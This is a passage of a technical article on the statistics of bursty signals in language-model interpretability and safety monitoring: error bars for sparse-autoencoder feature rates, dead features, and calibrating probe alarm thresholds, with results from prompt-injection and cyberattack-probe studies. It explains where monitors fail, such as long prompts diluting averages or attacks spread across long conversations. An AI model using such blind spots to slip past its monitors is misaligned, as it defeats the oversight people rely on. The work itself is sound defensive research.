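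*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives another example, besides OpenAI's figures for users and messages, where one rate can't be calculated from the other. It comes from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, in which four of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. One of the four disrupted the model in only about half of the sampled responses. Readers therefore know the share of prompts that led to such a response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

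The next step is to correct the standard error of the token rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences into model evaluation, for tests that ask several questions about the same passage. Miller's formula takes each score's deviation from the overall average and adds up the products of deviations for all pairs within a cluster, including each score paired with itself. For firings, each document's sum is just the square of the gap between its actual and expected counts:

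SE = (1/n) × √ Σ (x_c − n_c p̂)²

Here x_c is the number of firings in document c, n_c is the number of tokens in that document, p̂ is the overall firing rate per token, and n is the total number of tokens. The formula doesn't require an estimate of ρ, and it works for documents of different lengths.

For feature B, a document without firings is 0.1 below the expected count and adds 0.01 to the sum of squared deviations. A document with 50 firings adds about 2,490. The 9,980 documents without firings together add only about 100 to a total of about 99,000, so the standard error depends almost entirely on the 20 documents in which B fires.

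On real benchmarks, Miller found that clustered standard errors were between 1.1 and 3.05 times as large as ordinary ones. For B the ratio is about ten. The benchmark with a ratio of 1.1 has a ρ of roughly 0.1, similar to B's, but much smaller clusters, with only about three questions per passage.

Researchers who use the design effect instead of this formula need to account for unequal document lengths. The right value for m is Σn_c² / Σn_c, which is larger than the average length because long documents contain more pairs of tokens. If half the documents had 100 tokens and half had 1,900, the average would be 1,000 but the right value would be 1,810. With B's ρ, the design effect would be about 178 instead of 99. Anglin considers the average length a reasonable approximation, but Noonan gives an example in which using it makes the standard error 29% too small.

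Noonan also compared a formula like Miller's with direct resampling on the news documents. The formula's effective sample sizes were within 8% of those measured by resampling, although document length and score were related at the lower cutoffs.

A bootstrap is an alternative that avoids formulas:

1. Draw 10,000 documents at random from the 10,000 in the sample, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
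2. Keep every token of each document drawn, and compute the token rate and document rate.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each rate.

Drawing individual tokens instead would break up the bursts and again give the margin of about 6% either way that is right for A. If several documents come from the same user, the researcher should draw users rather than documents. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparing models that includes a bootstrap of whole clusters.

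Both methods become less reliable when there are few clusters. Anglin simulated a classifier that was right 90% of the time on average, with a ρ of about 0.1 between texts by the same person. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, 95% intervals from a cluster bootstrap contained the true value only 91.7% of the time, even with a correction for small samples. Intervals from a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws people and then draws again from each person's texts, contained it 94.7% of the time, as did intervals from a formula based on the effective sample size with a further correction for the number of people.

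Neither solution would help much with B. The correction would be based on 10,000 documents, although only 20 of them contain firings. Redrawing tokens within documents would increase the variance by only about 1%, because nearly all of the variance is between documents. If the sample missed the documents with hundreds of firings, both the estimated rate and its standard error would be too low. It therefore helps to report how many documents contained firings and how many firings came from the document with the most.

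### Comparing two collections of text

A wrong margin of error matters most when researchers test whether a feature fires more often in one collection than in another, such as transcripts from two versions of a model. Suppose B has the same true rate in both collections, and each sample contains 10,000 documents. A test that assumes independent tokens would report a difference about 84% of the time instead of the intended 5%, because the true standard error is ten times as large as the test assumes.

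Lijffijt and colleagues found that their thresholds for single words rose when they drew whole texts. They also looked for words that were unusually frequent in one group of texts from the British National Corpus compared with another. At a significance level of 0.1%, the test that assumes independence found 183 such words in fiction by men compared with fiction by women, while resampling whole texts found 119. They also split a San Francisco newspaper from 1900 to 1909 into three periods and compared each with the other two. Resampling whole texts reduced the total for the newspaper from 373 words to 185.

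So about half of the apparent changes in the newspaper's vocabulary may have been due to bursts. Lijffijt and colleagues call these words false positives, though they had no independent list of words whose use had really changed. The reduction was smaller for transcribed conversation, from 381 words to 314, which suggests the size of the problem depends on the kind of text.

### More documents or more tokens per document

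With a budget of 10 million scored tokens, a researcher could score 10,000 documents in full or a few random tokens from each of many more. A's relative standard error would be 3.2% in every case, but B's would vary a lot:

| Documents | Tokens scored in each | Design effect for B | Relative standard error for B | Tokens the model must process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 99 | 31% | 10 million |
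| 100,000 | 100 | 10.7 | 10% | about 99 million |
| 1 million | 10 | 1.9 | 4.3% | about 910 million |
| 10 million | 1 | 1 | 3.2% | about 5 billion |

As the last column shows, scoring 100 random tokens from a 1,000-token document takes nearly as much processing as scoring every token. A feature's activation at one token depends on the text before it, so the model has to process the document up to the last token being scored.

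Almost all of the gain in precision comes from the additional documents. B's relative standard error is 10.3% when the researcher scores 100 tokens in each of the 100,000 documents, and scoring every document in full would reduce it only to 9.9%.

Whether to skip tokens therefore depends on what scoring costs. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, separate the cost per token of generating activations, C_gen, from the cost of running them through the SAE, C_SAE. For documents of L tokens, minimising the variance for a given total cost gives the best number of tokens to score in each:

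m = √[(L × C_gen / C_SAE) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

If generating activations takes as much compute as scoring them, the best B is about 96, which reaches a given precision with 40% less compute than scoring everything. If generating them takes ten times as much compute as scoring them, the best B is about 300, but the saving is only about 4%, so scoring whole documents is the simpler choice.

Scoring only some tokens also makes it impossible to observe the document rate directly. With 100 random tokens per document, A would be detected in 1.0% of documents instead of 9.5%, and B in about 0.17% instead of 0.2%.

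Some training methods for SAEs discard most of the activations the model produces. In experiments on how much data SAEs need, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept as little as 1% of the activations from each batch of text. This gives a varied training set, but the model still has to compute the other 99%.

Cutting documents short reduces processing. *Llama Scope* (2024) used at most the first 1,024 tokens of each document for its SAEs. Processing only the first 100 tokens of 100,000 documents would take about as much computation as processing 10,000 full ones. But this would measure the firing rate only in openings. An agent may not do anything dangerous until late in a long run, and a sample of openings would miss it. Consecutive tokens are probably also more alike than scattered ones, so the gain in precision would be smaller than the table suggests.

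### Features that seem dead

A dead feature never fires on any input. Nobody can test every input, so researchers use a sample. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) counts a feature as dead if it never fires in the evaluation set. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) checks features during training and resets those that fired on fewer than five tokens in a recent window.

Koriagin and colleagues note that if tokens were independent, a feature that fires on a fraction p of tokens would be absent from a sample of U tokens with probability (1 − p)^U. For a million tokens and a rate of 1 in 10,000, that probability is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. They warn that activations in the same context are correlated, and use the formula only to explain why varied data matters.

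For whole documents, the calculation has to use the document rate. A million tokens make 1,000 documents, so the chance that B never fires is:

(1 − 0.002)^1000 ≈ 13.5%

A researcher would wrongly count 13 or 14 of 100 independent features like B as dead, but would practically never miss a feature like A. If the rule required at least five firings, B would fail it about 16% of the time.

Other filters can have the same effect. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods of writing text that activates chosen features, discards features with a token rate below 0.001%. B's true rate is ten times that limit, but an estimate from 1,000 documents would fall below it about 18% of the time.

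*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) requires a feature to activate on at least 15 texts among 2 million tokens. If those texts were 1,000-token documents, A would activate in about 190 of them and B in about four, so the filter would almost always exclude B.

Shuffling can help, but only if it brings in tokens from more documents. Here is the chance that B is missing from a million tokens under three designs:

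| Source of the million tokens | Chance that B never fires |
|---|---|
| 1,000 whole documents | 13.5% |
| 250 random tokens from each of 4,000 documents | about 0.05% |
| One random token from each of a million documents | practically zero |

Shuffling the tokens of 1,000 whole documents leaves the chance at 13.5%, since it doesn't add any documents. Many SAE projects shuffle in roughly this way. *Gemma Scope* (2024) shuffled activations in buckets of about a million. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that researchers settle for this because a full shuffle would require storing activations for the entire dataset. Koriagin and colleagues report 8 KiB per activation for Llama-3.1 8B, so a million activations take up about 8 gigabytes, and their full training set of 1.28 billion would take up about 10 terabytes.

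Shuffling within a bucket does change how firings are spread over training. A batch of 4,096 tokens in the original order comes from about four documents. B is absent from more than 99% of such batches, then fires dozens of times in one. Shuffling scatters these firings over many batches. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that shuffling a buffer of a million activations was important with sequences of 2,048 tokens. Earlier work with 128-token sequences had not found this. This may be because a million tokens come from about 7,800 short sequences but only about 490 long ones, though the two studies also used different models.

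Repeating the data can't teach an SAE a feature that never occurs in it. Koriagin and colleagues found that an SAE with about 16,000 features did nearly as well when trained 64 times on the same 20 million activations as when trained on 1.28 billion different ones. But their main measure was how much of the variance in activations the SAE explained, which a rare feature hardly affects. If the 20 million activations came from 20,000 documents, a feature that occurs in 1 document in 100,000 would have an 82% chance of being absent from all of them.

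Some features never fire for reasons unrelated to sampling. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traces many dead features to a few activation dimensions with large, nearly constant values. Depending on a feature's direction, these values can keep its input to the ReLU function below zero on every token. With the same settings, almost no features died in an SAE for the language model GPT-2, but 72% died in one for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. Subtracting the average activation before training prevented this kind of death, and the researchers could train an SAE without dead features for every language model they tested.

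A researcher could tell the two cases apart by recording the feature's value before the ReLU. If the value is far below zero and varies little from token to token, the feature is probably dead. If it varies a lot with the text, the feature may fire on kinds of documents that the sample lacks, and a new sample from other sources would be a better test than more tokens from the same ones.

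## Setting alarm thresholds on bursty signals

A monitor's false alarms can be scattered across many conversations, like feature A's firings, or concentrated in a few, like feature B's. Suppose the monitor's score wrongly exceeds the threshold on 0.01% of tokens, and a single high score flags a 1,000-token conversation. Using the earlier calculations for A and B, reviewers will open about 95,000 harmless conversations per million if the false alarms are scattered, but only about 2,000 if they are concentrated.

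*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes while a model writes its answer. A developer can set it to stop the answer as soon as a single token's score passes a threshold. If the probe made errors like A's, the library would cut off 9.5% of harmless answers, even though the probe would be right about 99.99% of harmless tokens.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the general relation in a study of monitors for AI agents. If a harmless conversation gives the monitor n independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability p, the chance of at least one is:

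1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If errors are independent, an error rate of 5% per chance gives a 40.1% probability of at least one error over ten chances and 64.2% over twenty. Without independence, the probability of a false alarm in a conversation can be anything from p, if all n chances produce errors together, to np, if no two errors ever occur in the same conversation. For a rate of 0.01% and 1,000 tokens, the range is 0.01% to 10%, the same as for the document rate earlier. Testing the probe on more tokens would give a better estimate of p but would not narrow this range.

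### Requiring several firings

An obvious way to reduce false alarms is to flag a conversation only after several high scores. This is how many harmless conversations per million the monitor would flag, with the K-mixture and the negative binomial fitted to B as before:

| High scores needed | Errors like A | Errors like B, K-mixture | Errors like B, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
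| 3 | 155 | 1,920 | 1,470 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 1,670 | 1,010 |
| 51 | practically 0 | 730 | 470 |

Requiring three high scores removes nearly all of A's false alarms but leaves most of B's. Even a threshold of 51 leaves more than a third of B's under the K-mixture and almost a quarter under the negative binomial. At that threshold, the monitor would also miss any attack that produces fewer than 51 high scores, such as a one-sentence request for malware.

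A minimum count removes scattered noise but not bursty errors. Bursty errors probably come from harmless conversations that resemble dangerous ones throughout, such as a long lesson on defending a network. Counting more tokens in such a conversation mostly repeats the same mistake. To remove these errors, developers need to train the probe on similar harmless conversations or check them by another method.

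A fixed minimum also produces too many false alarms in long conversations. With errors like A's, a rule of three high scores flags 0.016% of conversations of 1,000 tokens, 8% of those with 10,000 tokens and 99.7% of those with 100,000. Requiring the three scores to fall within 100 tokens of each other reduces the last figure to about 0.05%, but the monitor would then miss an attacker who spreads the work over a long conversation.

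### The extremal index

Statisticians who study floods and heatwaves have the same problem, because extreme days tend to come in groups. Their correction goes back to Leadbetter's 1983 paper on the largest value in a long sequence, *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*.

Take n scores and a high threshold, and let τ be the expected number of scores above it. If the scores are independent, the chance that none exceeds the threshold is about e^(−τ). Leadbetter showed that for a wide class of dependent sequences it is instead:

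P(no score exceeds the threshold) ≈ e^(−θτ)

The number θ, between 0 and 1, is the extremal index. A value of 1 means the high scores don't cluster. Leadbetter also proved that if independent scores would all stay below the threshold with probability ρ, the dependent ones do so with probability ρ^θ. The maximum of n dependent scores therefore behaves like the maximum of θn independent ones.

The extremal index is usually one divided by the average number of high scores in a cluster. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) gives an example in which large values typically come in threes, so θ is 1/3. B's firings come in groups of 50 on average, so its θ is 0.02. With τ = 0.1 firings expected per conversation, the formula gives:

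- for A, 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5% of conversations flagged
- for B, 1 − e^(−0.02 × 0.1), or 0.2% of conversations flagged

These match the document rates. The formula also works in reverse. To flag a share α of harmless conversations with n tokens each, the threshold should let through a token rate of:

p = −ln(1 − α) / (θn)

For a 1% budget and 1,000 tokens, p is 0.001% if θ is 1 and 0.05% if θ is 0.02. Someone who assumed independence for errors like B's would therefore set the threshold far too high, allowing only a fiftieth of the token-level errors the budget permits. The higher threshold would keep the reviewers' workload low but miss more attacks.

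Estimating θ requires a rule for where a cluster ends. One option is to cut the sequence into equal blocks and count each block with at least one high score as a cluster. Another, which *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) describes, is to end a cluster after a fixed number of consecutive tokens without a high score. The estimate of θ is the number of clusters divided by the number of high scores.

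If B's 50 firings came in ten separate runs of five, a short waiting period would give ten clusters per conversation and a θ of 0.2. The formula would then predict that the monitor flags 2% of conversations, ten times too many. The whole conversation should count as one cluster if the monitor raises at most one alarm per conversation, but each run should count separately if each passage goes to a reviewer.

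Ferro and Segers also found, in *Inference for clusters of extreme values* (2003), that this choice often has a large effect on the results. Their method estimates θ from the times between high values, without first defining clusters. In *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index* (2018), Abadi, Freitas and Freitas constructed deliberately unusual processes for which θ does not equal one over the average cluster size.

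A bigger concern for conversations is that the theory assumes a stationary sequence, with high scores equally likely at every point, and near independence between distant stretches. With a θ of 0.02 and the same token rate, it predicts that a monitor with errors like B's would flag 18% of harmless 100,000-token conversations. That would be right if bursts could start anywhere, but if B fires only in conversations on one subject, most long conversations will have no firings and a few will have thousands. The extremal index is therefore better suited to one long agent run with changing tasks than to a mixed collection of chats.

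### Rules for combining scores

Counting high scores discards information about how high they were. A monitor can instead combine the scores s₁, …, sₙ into one number and compare that with a threshold. Four common rules are:

- mean: the sum of all scores divided by n
- maximum: the highest single score
- rolling mean: the highest average over any w consecutive tokens
- decaying state: the highest value of h(t), where h(t) = λ h(t−1) + (1 − λ) s(t)

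The following calculation applies them to four invented signals, each in a conversation of 1,000 tokens where all other scores are zero. The rolling mean covers ten tokens, and there are two decaying states, one that forgets quickly and one that forgets slowly:

| Signal | Mean | Maximum | Rolling mean | State, λ = 0.5 | State, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token scoring 10 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
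| 20 consecutive tokens scoring 6 | 0.12 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.1 |
| Every tenth token scoring 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Every token scoring 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The maximum is highest for the single spike, whether that spike is a short malicious request or one accidental high score. The rolling mean is highest for the compact run, and the mean is highest for weak evidence that lasts the whole conversation. The slow state gives that evidence and the compact run almost equal scores. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the mean for the compact run would fall to 0.0012, but the other rules would still give it the same score.

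The slow state hardly reacts to a single spike because it averages over many tokens. For independent noise, a decaying state reduces the variance as much as a plain average of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) tokens, which is three tokens if λ is 0.5 and 199 if λ is 0.99. So the fast state is closer to a maximum than to a mean.

Averaging is much less effective against bursty noise than against independent noise. The average of ten independent scores has a standard deviation 32% of a single score's, but if the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the figure is 74%. These rules can only favour one burst shape over another, so none of them can separate a true burst from a false one with the same shape and height.

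### What happened with very long prompts

The Gemini probes for cyberattack requests are a good test of these rules, because Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on short prompts and then tried them on very long ones. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and each contained a coding question and whole code repositories. For the long attacks, the researchers placed a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

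| Rule | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Mean with learned weights (attention) | 0.3% | 0% | 87.88% |
| Decaying state, λ = 0.5 | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Sum of 20 maxima (MultiMax) | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Rolling mean over ten tokens, with learned weights | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

The mean missed almost every harmful request because a few hundred tokens barely change an average over 900,000 others. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, had nearly the same problem. MultiMax avoids this dilution by computing 20 scores for each token, taking the maximum of each score over the whole prompt, and adding up the maxima. But each maximum is taken over 900,000 tokens, any of which can produce a false peak.

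Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling mean for further experiments. Judging by the percentages, the test had 231 long attacks, of which the rolling mean missed seven and the decaying state missed four. The difference in false alarms is much clearer. Of the 812 long harmless prompts, the rolling mean flagged about 10 and the decaying state about 110.

The methods compared differ in more than their rules. The rolling-mean and MultiMax probes first passed the activations through a small neural network, while the plain mean and the decaying state used a linear probe. Results for MultiMax also varied a lot with the random starting values used in training. The threshold depends on the researchers' choice to give a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack.

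Comparing the first two columns gives some indication of how bursty the errors were. If the short prompts had 10,000 tokens and the decaying state's false alarms were scattered, its 1.01% rate on those prompts would rise to about 60% on prompts of 900,000 tokens, and higher if the short prompts were shorter. The actual rate was 13.55%, so either the errors clustered in particular prompts, or code repositories set off the probe less often than users' own requests did. MultiMax's 82% looks more like the result of scattered errors.

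Conversations about security show what happens when the errors are bursty. Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on harmless conversations that discussed cybersecurity over several turns without ever becoming malicious, and on similar conversations that escalated into attacks:

| Rule | Harmless security conversations flagged | Escalating attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.20% | 63.32% |
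| Decaying state, λ = 0.5 | 75.41% | 5.41% |
| Rolling mean over ten tokens, with learned weights | 11.48% | 26.25% |

The decaying state caught nearly all the attacks but flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations. The rolling mean was a better compromise, but it still missed a quarter of the attacks. The false-alarm rates are all multiples of 1/61, so there were probably only 61 harmless conversations, and the exact rates are uncertain.

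Two remedies worked better than changing the rule alone. Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced its misses on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, with 1.17% of long harmless prompts flagged, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The other remedy was a cascade, in which the probe classifies the prompts it scores very low or very high and a language model classifies the rest. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or the language model alone.

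A cascade is particularly useful against bursty errors because the second model can identify a conversation as a security lesson when the probe outputs only a run of high scores. Bursty errors also take less compute to check, because the second model processes far fewer harmless conversations.

### When the signal has to last

Some monitors don't check every token and might run only when an agent is about to send money or delete a file. By then, a malicious instruction may be hundreds of tokens back. Luo and colleagues studied this situation with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool-using agents encounter prompt injections in emails, web pages and other material.

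The researchers took recorded runs of a Llama 3.3 70B agent on banking, travel and office tasks. Some runs contained an injection, and others only harmless text. The researchers kept only injections that had failed, because an agent that obeys an injection usually does something blatant, such as transferring money to a stranger. A probe could score well on such runs by detecting the transfer instead of the injection.

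The researchers used Gemma 2 2B as an outside monitor for these runs. They trained a probe on the model's activations at the last token of the suspicious text, then applied it without retraining at points up to 350 tokens later. They compared the slowest 1% of features (164) with the fastest half (8,192) in their SAE with memory.

At the end of the injection, the fast features and the standard SAEs gave the strongest signal. Further past it, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slow features kept a clearer signal. The researchers also tested whether the monitor used this information. They asked Gemma whether the run contained an injection and pushed its activations along each probe's learned direction by 10% of the activations' size. Pushing along the slow features' direction shifted the answer towards "yes" more strongly and consistently than pushing along the others.

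This supports a decaying state for monitors that check only at certain moments, though the study didn't set an alarm threshold or measure false alarms per run. A monitor that reads every token could instead remember the maximum of the fast features, since they were strongest when the injection appeared. But remembering also makes false signals last longer. To keep half its value after 350 tokens, a state needs a λ of about 0.998, and one harmless email about phishing would then raise the score long after the agent had moved on.

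### Locating the burst

Reviewers also need to know which part of a long conversation to read. Kleinberg's *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* addresses a similar question for email and news, where a topic appears, intensifies for a while and then fades. The simplest version of the method has two states, a baseline and a bursty state in which the event is more frequent. The output is the best sequence of states for the whole stream, according to the documentation of *burst detection*, a Python package for the method on PyPI.

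For a feature, one could define the best sequence as the one with the lowest total cost:

cost = −Σ ln P(firing or silence at token t, given the state) + c × (number of switches into the bursty state)

Suppose the feature fires on 0.01% of tokens in the baseline state and on 5% in the bursty state, and the penalty c for switching to the bursty state is 10. Each firing then adds ln(0.05/0.0001), or 6.2, to the evidence for the bursty state, and each silent token subtracts about 0.05. One firing is therefore not enough for a switch, but two are if at most 47 silent tokens separate them. Once a burst has started, it continues through silences of up to about 195 tokens between firings.

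With these settings, errors like A's would produce a burst in about 470 conversations per million. The detector would still find most of B's bursts, because it can't distinguish dangerous bursts from harmless ones, but it would mark where each burst begins and ends for a reviewer. The method is better for reviewing conversations afterwards than for stopping an agent as it acts, because later tokens can change which sequence is best for the earlier ones.

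### Choosing a threshold from safe conversations

None of these rules comes with a threshold. Choosing one from the extremal index would require an estimate of θ and an assumption that it stays the same. Gao's calibration method avoids both by working directly with whole alarm units:

1. Decide what counts as one unit, such as a conversation or a task.
2. Collect m safe units that played no part in training. They must be independent of each other and come from the same mix as the units the monitor will see in use.
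3. Record the maximum score in each unit.
4. Sort these maxima from highest to lowest and choose one of them as the threshold.
5. In use, raise an alarm only if a score is strictly higher than the threshold.

A safe conversation with 500 high scores contributes one number, just like a conversation with a single high score, so the method automatically accounts for clustering within a conversation. If several conversations come from the same user or are attempts at the same task, they may have to count as one unit.

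How far down the sorted list can the threshold be? Suppose the budget allows false alarms in at most 5% of safe units, and we want 95% confidence that the threshold respects it. Consider the score that exactly 5% of all safe units exceed. A threshold below this score would break the budget. If the threshold is the highest of the m maxima, it falls below only if all m sampled units do, which has a probability of 0.95^m. We need this to be at most 5%:

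0.95^m ≤ 0.05

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

So at least 59 safe units are necessary. For a budget α and an allowed chance of failure δ, the general formula is m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α). With 95% confidence, it gives:

| False alarm budget per unit | Minimum number of safe units |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Even a 0.1% limit on false alarms allows 1,000 of them in a million conversations, so a large service may need thousands of safe conversations to set a threshold. With too few safe conversations, Gao's method sets no threshold and the monitor raises no alarms. Reporting the resulting false alarm rate of zero as a success would be a mistake.

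With more units, the threshold can be lower on the list. The r-th highest maximum is acceptable if the chance that fewer than r sampled units exceed the critical score is at most δ:

Σ C(m, i) αⁱ (1 − α)^(m−i) ≤ δ, summing over i from 0 to r − 1

With 100 safe units, this allows the second-highest maximum for a 5% budget and the fifth-highest for 10%.

The minimum of 59 units is enough to keep false alarms within the budget, but it sets the threshold higher than necessary. With the highest maximum as the threshold, the expected false alarm rate is 1/60, or 1.7%, far below the 5% allowed. With 372 units, which Gao had for one test, the threshold can be the twelfth-highest maximum, and the expected rate is 3.2%. A larger sample therefore allows a lower threshold, which helps the monitor catch more attacks without exceeding the budget.

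### High scores on a benchmark, few useful alarms

Researchers often summarise a probe's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous example scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, counting ties as half. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

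A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. Suppose 8% of safe units score higher than every dangerous unit, and the other 92% score lower than every dangerous unit. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 5% of safe units falls within the top 8%'s scores, so it catches no dangerous units. Errors like B's can produce this pattern because they give a small group of harmless conversations very high scores.

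Gao found a similar failure on AgentDojo, with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent. The monitors had to predict, right after the agent read an injection, whether it would carry out the injected instruction. One monitor, which used activations averaged over the agent's whole input, had an AUROC of 0.92. But at the threshold for a 5% budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once, and at the threshold for a 10% budget, it caught four.

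The sample is small. Even with a true detection rate of 9%, the monitor would catch none of 38 cases about 3% of the time. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and therefore labelled the result as having insufficient support.

Alarms were also counted in an unusual unit, a case of ten attempts at the same task, and one false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the monitor. The AUROC of 0.92 was calculated on individual attempts. With ten attempts, a safe one is more likely to score high, which raises the threshold. When Gao kept only the first attempt of each case and recalibrated, a monitor that used text instead of activations caught 5 of 14 dangerous cases at the 5% setting. With all ten attempts, it caught 2 of 38. A company whose agents run each task once shouldn't expect the same threshold or detection rate as one whose agents retry.

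Three other monitors exceeded their 10% false-alarm budget. One used the activations at the last token before the agent's response, one used text, and one combined the two. They raised false alarms in 14, 15 and 15 of the 75 cases with safe attempts (18.7%, 20% and 20%). Gao calculated that 14 or more false alarms would have had a 0.17% probability if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two sets used different user tasks, and the thresholds apparently didn't transfer from one to the other.

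The method worked better on two other tests. On a benchmark of high-stakes requests, a monitor that combined activations and text had an AUROC of 0.957. At the 5% setting, it caught 64% of the positive examples, compared with 38% for text alone, and raised false alarms on only 0.7% of the negative ones. On predicting whether a model would refuse a request, the combined monitor had an AUROC of 0.935 and caught 72%, compared with 61% for text alone. Adding activations clearly helped in both tests, but neither catch rate reached Gao's target of 80%.

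A fourth test, with a web-browsing agent, had only 23 independent safe units for calibration. Even a 10% budget needs 29, so there was no threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.87.

In the refusal test, Gao also trained a probe specifically to do well at false alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A version for the 5% setting failed, catching 57% instead of 72%. These were exploratory experiments on test data Gao had already examined, but they show that the probe with the highest AUROC can be the worse alarm.

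An overall false alarm limit can also hide errors that cluster in one kind of task. At AgentDojo's 5% setting, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, where its false alarm rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall. Guaranteeing 5% separately for each of the benchmark's four groups of tasks would take at least 59 safe cases per group, or 236 in total. For 95% confidence that all four thresholds meet the limit, a simple correction raises this to 86 per group, or 344 in total, whereas Gao had 100.

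## Planning a sample to catch a rare behaviour

Catching a rare behaviour takes four steps. Someone has to sample a document that contains it, the feature has to fire there, the monitor has to raise an alarm, and a reviewer has to recognise what happened. For one document drawn at random, the chance of a catch is a product:

P(catch) = P(behaviour) × P(firing | behaviour) × P(alarm | firing) × P(recognition | alarm)

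The vertical bar means "given", and each factor is conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding. For n documents drawn independently, the chance of at least one catch is 1 − (1 − P(catch))ⁿ.

Suppose the feature fires in 80% of the documents with the behaviour, 70% of those firings lead to an alarm, and reviewers recognise the behaviour in 90% of those alarms. Reviewers then catch about 50% of the documents with the behaviour, so catching it takes about twice as many documents as it would with a perfect monitor and perfect reviewers.

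At a fixed token rate, burstiness makes it less likely that a sample includes the behaviour, but it can make the later steps more likely to succeed. Suppose the firings of A and B were instances of two dangerous behaviours, and a detector noticed each instance with a probability of 20%. With the K-mixture for B, a million documents would give:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with the behaviour | about 95,000 | about 2,000 |
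| Documents where the detector notices it | about 20,000 | about 1,850 |
| Share noticed | 21% | 93% |

A appears in 48 times as many documents as B, but the detector notices it in only 11 times as many. A stricter alarm can make B easier to catch than A. If the detector noticed every instance but the alarm required three in one document, a 95% chance of an alarm would take more than 19,000 documents for A and about 1,560 for B. Reviewers probably also find B easier to recognise, since a typical document with B contains dozens of instances.

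Probes often need so little compute that they can run on all traffic, which leaves no document unsampled. Sampling still matters for monitors that need more compute, for audits by people, and for tests before a model's release, where researchers have to generate every answer they examine.

### How many documents to read

If a share d of documents contains the behaviour, n independent documents all miss it with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. For a chance C of including it at least once, the sample size is:

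n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − d)

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Document rate | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Documents needed for a 95% chance | 30 | 1,497 |
| Documents needed for a 99% chance | 47 | 2,301 |
| Chance that 500 documents miss it | practically zero | 37% |

One document is enough to show that a behaviour exists, but not to learn what tends to cause it. A researcher would need to sample about 4,600 documents for a 95% chance of getting at least five with B.

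The formula requires the document rate, which researchers often don't know in advance. If they know only the token rate of A and B, the sample size for a 95% chance of catching the behaviour could be anything from 29 to 29,956. Researchers can instead choose a document rate high enough to worry about and plan the sample for that rate.

### Fresh prompts or repeated ones

Before a model's release, researchers can try many prompts once each or fewer prompts several times each. The better choice depends on the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt shows the behaviour.

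Suppose 1 prompt in 5,000 elicits a behaviour half the time and the others never do, so 1 answer in 10,000 shows the behaviour overall. If researchers sample one answer to each of 10,000 random prompts, they miss it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If they instead sample ten answers to each of 1,000 random prompts, they miss it 82% of the time, because they probably have no prompt that elicits it. If they do have one, ten answers will almost certainly show the behaviour.

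In general, let s be the share of susceptible prompts, q the elicitation probability for those prompts, N the number of prompts and m the number of answers to each:

P(miss) = [1 − s(1 − (1 − q)ᵐ)]ᴺ

Here is how often 10,000 answers miss three behaviours that are equally common overall:

| Design | 1 prompt in 5,000, half the time | 1 prompt in 100, 1% of the time | Every prompt, 0.01% of the time |
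|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 5,000 prompts, 2 answers each | 47% | 37% | 37% |
| 2,000 prompts, 5 answers each | 68% | 38% | 37% |
| 1,000 prompts, 10 answers each | 82% | 38% | 37% |
| 100 prompts, 100 answers each | 98% | 53% | 37% |

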